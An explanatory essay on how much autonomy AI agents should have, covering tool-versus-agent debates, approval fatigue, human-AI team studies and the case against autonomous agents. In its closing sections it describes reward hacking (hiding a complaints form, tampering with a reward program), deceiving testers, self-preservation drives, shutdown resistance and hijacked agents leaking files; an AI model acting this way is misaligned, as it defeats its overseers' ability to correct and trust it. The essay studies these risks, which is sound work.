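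*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, describes five roles for the user. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a programmer uses AI to fix the bug. The AI could be the same model with the same tools in every row of this table.

| Programmer's role | Who plans the repair | Who does the work | How she can stop it |
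|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | She does | She does, with suggestions from the AI | She ignores the suggestion |
| Collaborator | Both | Both, on separate parts | She takes over the AI's part |
| Consultant | The AI, with her advice | The AI | She pauses it and asks for changes |
| Approver | The AI | The AI, with her permission for risky steps | She refuses permission |
| Observer | The AI | The AI | She switches everything off |

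If the programmer is a consultant, the AI might ask her how the shop should treat customers it has already charged twice. If she is an approver, the AI would choose automatic refunds itself and ask her only to approve or reject them. According to the essay, the observer role is risky because errors can build up with nobody there to correct them. The role may still suit a sealed test environment, or work so complicated that a person's corrections would make it worse.

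Autonomy in this sense is a design choice, separate from ability. A program that can only use a calculator is highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised. Developers can give a far more capable system little autonomy by making it ask before every step. Less autonomy doesn't always make an agent safer. If the only safeguard against a harmful action is a single click of approval, the agent is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

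The essay's proposal for measuring autonomy is less convincing. It suggests running an agent without help, adding help in stages until the agent succeeds, and rating it by how much help it needed. But a weak agent would need a lot of help no matter how its developers had designed it, so the test partly measures ability, not just autonomy.

In a 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, proposed that products include an "autonomy slider" so that users can choose how much the AI does on its own. One of his examples was the programming editor Cursor, where a user can accept the next few words, have the AI rewrite a selected passage or let it change the whole project. He compared this to Iron Man's suit, which can work under its wearer's control or fly off by itself, and advised developers to build tools that users control before building ones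 that act alone. The developer still chooses the slider's default setting, though, and many people never change defaults.

### The same choice since 1960

In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described computers as assistants. He had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, such as finding data or plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this routine work while people set goals and judged results. But he accepted that machines might eventually do most of the thinking alone. He guessed that people would work with computers this way for about 15 years before then, though he said it might be 10 or 500.

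In 1997 the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether software should act on its users' behalf. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, such as dragging a file into a folder, in which people act on visible objects, see the result at once and can undo it. He thought people should be able to predict what software will do and feel responsible for the result. Maes replied that there was too much fast-changing information for people to handle it all themselves, so software should learn their habits and do some of the work in the background.

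Maes had already built an email agent with two confidence thresholds set by the user. The agent acted when its confidence was above the higher threshold and only made a suggestion when it was between the two. Karpathy's slider is much the same idea, about thirty years later. The two sides of the debate also disagreed less than they seemed to, since Maes saw agents as an addition to direct manipulation and agreed that users need to understand and control them.

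Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied the distinction to far more powerful AI in 2012. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes his proposal at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky's tool and agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to the user. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and shows the best one, but has no reason to trick a driver who prefers another. Karnofsky thought a tool AGI was possible and would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

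One difficulty is that an assistant's advice also affects the world. When thousands of drivers follow the same directions, they change the traffic, and Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere blame navigation apps for making it worse. As users come to trust a tool, they may also check its output less, and its summary may leave out a drawback they would have cared about.

*What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, an online discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, includes the example of a medical program that chooses its reports according to whether they make the disease disappear. Such a program could succeed by frightening the patient into suicide. One participant answers that this program is an agent, because a tool would work out its answer separately from how to present it. So a system that only outputs text can still be an agent in Karnofsky's sense.

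His proposal also requires that programmers can separate the calculation from the action. In an LLM system they can, because the harness can hold any action the model requests until someone approves it. But they can't look up which quantity, if any, the network is optimizing, as they could with a route planner. Building an LLM system as a tool therefore prevents unapproved actions but doesn't guarantee honest advice.

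### Agents don't have to wait for people

Gwern argues that agents will beat tools in two ways, and the simpler one is speed. Suppose the person's part of a job takes a share h of the total time. If AI makes the rest of the job k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ [h + (1 − h)/k]

However large k gets, this can't exceed 1/h. In Gwern's example, if a person causes half the delay in a high-speed trading system, speeding up the rest can never make the system more than twice as fast.

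As the AI gets faster, the person's approvals take up a larger share of the total time. Suppose the shop's repair takes two hours and the programmer spends 12 minutes of that on approvals, so h is 0.1. An AI that does the rest ten times faster cuts the total to about 23 minutes, and her 12 minutes are now more than half of it. This gives her employer a much stronger reason to drop the approvals.

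The best objection is that avoiding a disaster is often worth more than speed. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost it about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes in 2012, while people struggled to step in quickly enough. Trading firms may have to accept that risk to compete, but a shop would wait 12 minutes to avoid charging everyone twice. The programmer can also set other agents to work while she reads, so the wait holds up little else. But at 12 minutes each, she can approve only 40 repairs in an eight-hour day. Gwern's argument is therefore strongest for firms that can tolerate mistakes and have far more work than their staff can check.

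Gwern adds that people want results more than advice. A driver, for example, would rather arrive without having to drive than get good directions. Opponents of advanced AI give a similar explanation. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, says that companies are trying to make AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It also claims that training an AI to be effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not developers want this. That claim is part of the safety case against agents.

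### Agents can choose what to examine

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how much computation to use on a problem and which experiment to run next. A system that has to work with whatever it receives needs more data or computing power to get the same result.

Finding the fault in the shop's software shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose the shop has released 1,024 versions since the last one known to work, and one of them introduced the fault. An agent can test the middle version for the fault and rule out half the possibilities. By repeating this, it finds the version that introduced the fault in 10 tests, because 2^10 = 1,024. If someone had to choose all the tests in advance, they would need to test 1,023 versions to guarantee an answer.

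Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also compares only the best possible systems, so an actual agent may well be worse than an actual tool.

The larger weakness is that choosing experiments doesn't require much autonomy. A tool could tell the programmer which version to test next, and she would find the fault in the same 10 tests. She could also let the AI run tests on a copy of the shop without giving it access to customers' money. Most of Gwern's examples are similarly limited, such as choosing training examples or deciding which part of an image to process in detail.

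Today's agents also get much of their knowledge from pretraining on text they didn't choose. Gwern allows for this, calling reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. But later developments support his general argument that choosing what to do next makes AI more capable. Reasoning models do much better than models that answer immediately, and nobody can win ARC Prize's latest games without experimenting. Developers still have to decide separately how much AI should do unsupervised.

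Eric Drexler made a broader version of this objection in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many services, each with a bounded task. One service would find the shop's fault, another would write a repair and a third would test it, and each would stop when its task was done. Drexler thought AI research could work the same way, with some services proposing experiments and others running them or judging the results. AI could then help to improve AI without anyone giving a single system a broad goal to pursue on its own.

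Drexler didn't claim that this would stop people from building agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". It adds that if developers could build well-behaved AGI, with or without tools as its parts, it would probably be trivial to build badly behaved agents by the same methods. Someone could make something very like an agent by connecting the three repair services in a loop and giving them the goal of keeping the shop running. Drexler has a good answer to the claim that only autonomous agents can be highly capable, but a weaker one to the claim that competition will lead companies to build them anyway.

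### The case for replacing the whole job

Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025 that builds simulated workplaces for training AI, openly aims to automate all work. At its launch it estimated its potential market as everything workers earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. In its essay "The future of AI is already written", the company argued that technologies tend to arrive once the conditions for them exist, whatever people would prefer. It accepted that AI will mostly help workers while its abilities are limited, but expected AI that fully replaces workers to win in the long run because it will be more competitive.

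Full replacement is attractive because it can save a firm much more than assistance does. Suppose a programmer costs $100,000 a year and an AI assistant doubles her output. The firm now pays about $50,000, plus computing, for what used to be one programmer's work. If an agent could do the entire job for $5,000 of computing, the same work would cost about a tenth as much, and the firm could get more of it by running another copy instead of hiring someone.

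Mechanize's argument depends on the agent doing the "entire" job. If the agent can do 95% of the job but nobody can predict which 5% it will get wrong, the firm still needs a person who understands all of it. OpenAI's figures suggest that many jobs are like this, since most of the half-day research tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. Mechanize could reply that its claim is about the long run, but then the argument gives a company little guidance on what to build this year.

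The $60 trillion figure is also a poor guide to what AI companies could earn. If copies of an agent can do a job cheaply, competition will push down the price of that job, and most of the benefit will go to customers. A technology can also be profitable without being inevitable. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while other countries were building new ones. Getting every country to hold back at once is harder, and this is the strongest part of Mechanize's argument. But the company also makes its money from developers who want to automate work.

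### Approvals that people stop reading

Another argument for agents is that human approval may provide little control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In an experiment, paid testers who had seen 50 or more requests blocked a dangerous command less than a third as often as they did early in a session. Anthropic concluded that an automatic check should review each action instead, and in August it made this the default for most subscribers.

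The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because someone who read every request closely would also approve 97% of them if that many were harmless. The falling rate in the experiment is better evidence of carelessness, although the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its agent run longer without stopping.

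The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them. People evidently use their judgement when a question is worth asking, and a plan gives them far more to judge than a request to run one command. The best reply to the argument from inattention is therefore to ask people fewer and more important questions. Of the five roles, the programmer would then act more as a consultant than as an approver. The AI would have less autonomy over the plan and more over the individual steps.

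### What users do now

Most stretches of agent work are still short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They then became somewhat shorter, perhaps because many new users had joined.

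Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom but also interrupt it more. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Interruptions rise with experience from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic thinks people move from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, where more goes wrong. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it.

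Anthropic says models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. But a programmer whose agent fails half the time has good reason to supervise it closely. Anthropic also cautions that METR's estimate isn't directly comparable with figures for how long agents run, because it measures how long a task would take a person.

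People who code with an agent mostly keep the planning and hand over the details. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, with about 12 for people who knew the subject well and about five for novices. The study left out sessions that run without a person present, so it understates how much people delegate overall.

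How much people delegate also varies by product. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), a typical conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds in Anthropic's chat and office products, but one human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code sessions were more autonomous even when the products used models from the same family. This fits the view that autonomy is a design choice, although people who choose Claude Code may be keener to delegate.

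Delegation has not risen steadily in ordinary chat. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a task rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. But the share in which people collaborated with the model then rose slightly, from 52% in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. Anthropic (2026) also found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task, and more likely to go back and forth with it. These figures miss some delegation, because programmers have been moving their work out of chat.

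OpenAI's data on Codex, its programming agent, suggests a faster change. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated the hours, and the sample covered only users who let OpenAI train on their requests, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

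The phrase "at least one" may make the change look bigger than it is. If a user makes 100 requests and each has a 0.3% chance of being that large, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.997^100, or about 26%. The figure could mean that a quarter of users now regularly delegate whole days of work, or that three requests in a thousand are that large. The data also counts requests regardless of how well the agent completed them. Virtualization Review's *Codex study points to work's agentic AI future with some surprises* (2026) notes that the study doesn't directly show gains in productivity or software quality.

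OpenAI's own staff delegate much more work to agents than its customers do. Buteau's *Agentic AI turns work into delegation* reports that about two thirds of outside users ran only one agent at a time, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's staff. More than a quarter of the staff managed five or more at once. Other people may soon work this way, but OpenAI's staff also build the product and have colleagues who can fix it when it fails.

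## Do people working with AI do better than AI alone?

People who argue for assistants often assume that a person who can correct an AI's mistakes will do better than the AI alone. That depends on which of the AI's answers the person changes.

Suppose an insurer uses AI to judge whether claims are genuine. The AI is right 90% of the time, and the company's assessor, working alone, is right 75% of the time. If she replaces the AI's answer with her own on a random 20% of claims, the pair's accuracy is

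0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 75% = 87%

The insurer would have done better without her. In general, let q be the share of claims she overrides, a the AI's accuracy on those claims and h her own accuracy on the same claims. Her overrides leave every other claim as it was, so

change in accuracy = q × (h − a)

A person who can override an AI's judgments improves on the AI alone only if she is right more often than the AI on the claims she overrides. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of all claims and she is right on 75%. If she overrides only the strangest 10% of claims, where the AI is right half the time and she is still right 75% of the time, the pair is right on 92.5% of all claims, 2.5 points more than the AI alone. If the person is the better judge overall, the pair has to beat her too, so the AI must be more accurate than she is on the claims she leaves to it.

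It is hard for her to know when to override the AI. If each claim is either genuine or false, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's, the two disagree on 30% of claims. These disagreements include 22.5% of all claims where the AI is right and 7.5% where she is right, so the AI is right in three out of four. To improve on the AI's accuracy, she must be more than three times as likely to override it when she is right as when she is wrong. If she always chose correctly, the pair would reach 97.5% accuracy. But if she also got wrong every claim that the AI gets wrong, even perfect choices couldn't raise the pair above 90%.

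### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone on Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it.

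The pairs did worse when the comparison was with whichever of the two had been better alone:

| Results included | Pair against the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended work | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work has routine parts that a person can leave to the AI, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person's choice was final.

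The last two rows are a problem for the case for assistants, because tasks move from the first of them to the second as AI improves. One set of experiments in the review may help explain the results. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were 81% accurate on the birds, and with the AI's help they reached 90%. On the hotel reviews, people were only 55% accurate, barely better than guessing, and with the AI's help they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

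The comparison is slightly unfair to the human-AI pairs. Each experiment's baseline is the score of the person or the AI alone, whichever was higher. That baseline includes some luck, and an employer has to choose between the two before knowing which will do better. The experiments are also old, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most tested narrower systems than today's LLMs.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included AI working alone, and leaving out unusual experiments reduces the loss to 0.20. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with small checks by the researchers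 and by a model from another company. The review includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of its experiments must have used models well behind the best of late 2026. Still, the loss didn't disappear when researchers moved from narrow classifiers to chatbots.

The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as Alpöge and Claude did when he chose the approach and Claude worked out much of the proof. This is a correlation across very different experiments, and tasks that are easy to divide may suit human-AI pairs for other reasons.

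Giving doctors a strong model doesn't guarantee better diagnoses. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 by itself scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. By the formula above, the doctors must have overridden or ignored GPT-4 in many places where it was right. The trial doesn't show that GPT-4 could run a clinic, though, because the written cases already contained the symptoms and test results that a doctor would normally have to collect, and the researchers wrote the prompts for GPT-4's solo attempts.

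### Experienced programmers with AI

People may also misjudge whether AI is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR with 16 programmers working on large public projects. They had contributed to these projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, 246 in total, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

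On average, the programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards the programmers believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Becker and colleagues found that the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to clean up what they accepted. The programmers knew their projects very well, including unwritten conventions that the AI didn't follow. They were also free to ignore the AI, so at least part of the slowdown came from using it on the wrong tasks. Some said working with AI took less effort, and they may have been willing to give up a little speed for that.

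The trial compared people with and without AI, so it can't show whether people with AI do better than AI alone. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution unaided. But the agents left out tests or documentation that the projects required, so these projects still needed a person in early 2025.

METR ran the experiment again from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this time AI cut task times by 18% for the ten returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes a 9% slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study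 for that reason. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2.

This can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI, and AI saves one hour on eight of them and eight hours on the other two. AI saves 24% of her time across all ten, but if she keeps the two tasks where it helps most out of the study, the measured saving falls to 10%. The first trial may have had some of the same problem, since one participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he hadn't submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some programmers worked on other things while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. METR thinks the true saving by early 2026 was probably larger than it measured, but it can't tell from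 its data how much larger.

Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of people choosing what to submit. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) asked participants to make an AI training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Better models evidently help a person and an AI work faster together, but this doesn't show whether the person is still needed.

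### More code than people can check

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per month rose from 21.2 before the announcement to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

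AI didn't cause all of that increase. When He and colleagues allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate fell to 1.46 times. That estimate is still uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company was also keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so He and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound for other firms. Most of the gain came after months of use, and adoption made little difference in code begun before 2022. METR's first trial also took place in old, complicated projects, which may partly explain why its result looks so different.

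People at this company checked a smaller share of the work as the volume grew. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before. The dropped reviews may have rarely caught anything serious, or the damage may be slow to appear, since code can become harder to maintain without anyone undoing a change. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests made by a person with AI closed without explicit review. In cases like these, the AI is working mostly alone, even though the work is submitted under a person's name.

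Writing more code also doesn't mean that users get much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They estimate that autocomplete and agents together raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and the number of released versions by only 30%. Across four large app stores combined, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not.

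Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by arguing that AI's output and human work are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. If A is what AI contributes to a stage of the work, H is what people contribute and both count equally, this gives

output = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

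If A and H both start at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited A raises it by only 26%, because people still have to do part of the work. The equal weights are only an illustration, but output has a ceiling for any weights as long as the elasticity is below 1.

A supporter of agents could take this as a reason to automate the human part as well. That would help if people are slow at checking code that is already good enough to release, but much less if the difficulty is deciding what is worth building. The figures for app use suggest that deciding what to build is at least part of the difficulty, though Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people just hadn't found them yet.

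Even at Anthropic, people still directed most of the work in the autumn of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, which staff used mainly as an assistant, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR gave those answers very little weight, and its 2025 trial is a good reason to. Outsiders can't check the main finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

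### Losing the skill to check

Using an assistant can also change how well people perform without it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot and solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI. In the exam that followed, with no AI allowed, they scored 17% worse than students who had practised without it. A second group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. Those students solved even more practice problems and did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

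The students were learning a skill for the first time, and experts may be less vulnerable. The best-known evidence on experts comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that when experienced doctors worked without AI, they detected at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Nobody randomised the patients or the doctors, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. But missing these growths can lead to deaths, so clinics have good reason to keep measuring how well doctors do without AI.

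In the earlier insurer example, h falls if the assessor loses skill. She raised accuracy by 2.5 points by overriding the AI on the strangest tenth of claims, where she was right 75% of the time and the AI 50%. If years of accepting the AI's answers reduce her accuracy on those claims to 50%, she adds nothing. The insurer may not notice, since the AI still handles the ordinary claims well. The insurer could have her judge some claims without the AI every week, which would keep her in practice and show whether her accuracy is falling.

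### What a person can add

The surest way for a person to be right more often than an AI is to have information the AI lacks. For example, an accountant who knows that the board wants separate figures for a subsidiary should overrule an agent that combined them, however good the agent is at accounting. This advantage lasts only until someone gives the agent the same information, but noticing that the agent needs it is often harder than providing it.

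A person can also help by making different mistakes from the AI. In the insurer's yes-or-no example, the assessor and the AI agree on 70% of claims, and when they agree they are right 96% of the time. The insurer could accept those answers and send the other 30% of claims to an investigator. The assessor's judgement is then valuable even though she is wrong in most disagreements. This works only if she decides before seeing the AI's answer, since otherwise she may follow it. A second AI could do the same job more cheaply, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

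Besides accuracy, a reason to keep a person involved is that some choices depend on what that person wants. In the double-charging example, the shop's owner has to choose between refunding customers automatically and writing to them first. An agent can advise her, but no test of AI alone can show that it made this choice better than she did.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If a programmer wrongly blocks an agent's safe command, she loses a few minutes, but if she lets it delete a shop's customer records, the shop may go out of business. Her review could therefore be worthwhile even if she is wrong more often than the agent, provided she catches enough of the disastrous commands. A law that requires a named person to approve each decision doesn't make her better at catching them, and if she has no time to read what she approves, its only effect is to determine who is blamed.

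## What is the case against autonomous agents?

Opponents of autonomous agents say that developers shouldn't build some of these systems at all, even if a person reviews risky commands. They disagree about why. Some fear ordinary mistakes that nobody is in a position to stop, while others fear AI that pursues goals nobody gave it. Several economists would object even to agents that never went wrong, because workers lose bargaining power once a machine can replace them.

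### Giving up control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people rise as users hand over more control. All four researchers worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They rank systems by what the model decides.

| System | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
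| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the tools do |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

One paper draws on research, news and marketing about agents to examine how more autonomy would affect 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy. An agent that can shop for its user needs access to a bank account, so it could also empty the account. An outsider who hijacks an agent can make it send out confidential files. Neither example requires a highly intelligent AI or one with its own goals. LeCun also objects to agents because of their weaknesses, since he thinks LLMs can't predict the results of actions.

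Mitchell and colleagues concede that agents become more helpful as they need less guidance, and that greater freedom may lead to unforeseen solutions. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit. Their argument is stronger as a claim about only the last step on the scale, from multi-step to fully autonomous agents, since a multi-step agent can already do a great deal with tools its developers choose.

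But it is unclear where that last step begins. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top. An agent that repairs the shop's software inside a sealed copy would therefore count as fully autonomous on the scale but not under the definition. A ban based on the scale would cover most programming agents on sale, while one based on the definition would cover far fewer and would depend on how well the constraints hold.

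Their best example of human control comes from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and recognised a false alarm. Those people had more than one source of information. A Claude Code user often has little to go on except the agent's own request, so they are much less able to stop a mistake.

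### Goals that nobody chose

Yoshua Bengio thinks the greater danger comes from how developers train agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that training a system to pursue goals can give it goals nobody chose, and they describe several ways this can happen.

Suppose a company rewards an agent for reducing complaints about double charging. The agent could earn the full reward by hiding the complaints form. This is goal misspecification, also called the King Midas problem. Even with a well-chosen reward, the agent might learn to satisfy its testers instead of fixing the fault, and the two would look the same until the testers left. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent might also take control of the program that calculates its reward. Bengio and colleagues cite a developer that saw one of its models try this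 and fail.

A very capable agent has reasons to keep itself running, whatever its goal, with few exceptions. Pretraining could add to this problem, because a model that learns to imitate people may also imitate their wish to survive.

Part of this argument rests on a mathematical result that an agent maximising reward does best by tampering with the reward, if it can. The result doesn't show that training produces such an agent. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, and they appeal to the precautionary principle because the harm could be irreversible. But that principle doesn't determine how much medical or scientific progress people should give up to avoid an unknown risk. They respond by looking for a kind of AI that offers most of the benefits without being an agent.

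### How a Scientist AI would work

They call their proposal Scientist AI. Its developers would train it to explain and predict events instead of bringing them about. One part, the theory generator, proposes explanations for the data. It should propose each theory T with a probability that follows Bayes' rule:

P(T | D) ∝ P(T) × P(D | T)

Here D is the data, P(T) is how plausible the theory was beforehand, and P(D | T) is how well the theory predicts the data. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves P(T), so a theory that is ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less likely. Bengio and colleagues expect this to count against theories with hidden goals, because instructions for scheming take extra bits.

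The other part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories. For a question x and a possible answer y,

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(y | x, T)

where the sum covers every theory. Nobody can do this exactly for a realistic set of theories, so neural networks would approximate both parts.

When the Scientist AI acts as a guardrail, a separate agent proposes an action. The theory generator lists plausible readings of the safety rules, and the inference machine estimates the chance that the action would break at least one of them. Software blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch.

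Suppose the patch is meant to stop the online shop from charging customers twice, and the harm to avoid is losing genuine orders.

| Explanation of the fault | Before seeing the logs | Chance of these logs | After seeing the logs | Chance the patch loses orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers click "pay" twice | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.1% |
| The server repeats slow payments | 30% | 40% | 60% | 1% |
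| The order records are corrupt | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Multiplying the first two columns of numbers gives 0.06, 0.12 and 0.02, which add up to 0.20. Dividing each by 0.20 gives the probabilities after seeing the logs. The overall risk is then

0.30 × 0.1% + 0.60 × 1% + 0.10 × 20% ≈ 2.6%

At a 2% threshold, the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that relied only on the most likely explanation would have estimated the risk at 1% and let the patch through.

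The Scientist AI could also suggest the experiment that would best reduce its uncertainty, such as checking a backup of the order records. If someone runs this check and finds no corruption, the probabilities of the other two explanations rise to 33% and 67%. The risk falls to 0.7%, and the guardrail allows the patch.

The 2.6% means very little if the real cause is missing from the table of explanations. Bengio and colleagues accept that no practical search can guarantee finding every good theory. They would include theories that human scientists have already proposed and use stricter thresholds when the network's estimate is uncertain.

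### LawZero's safety case

In July 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, published a mathematical argument that such a predictor would be safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may not be able to detect from the system's answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) counts flattery as a mild example and resistance to shutdown as a serious one.

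The design has two main defences. First, the training data distinguishes "someone wrote X" from "X is true". A claim from the Flat Earth Society is therefore evidence about what the society says, and the predictor has to work out separately whether the claim is true. Similarly, it can learn that people want to survive without adopting survival as a goal. The second defence is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards a predictor for what happens in the world after it answers. Developers can add those outcomes to a later model's training data, but only as facts to explain.

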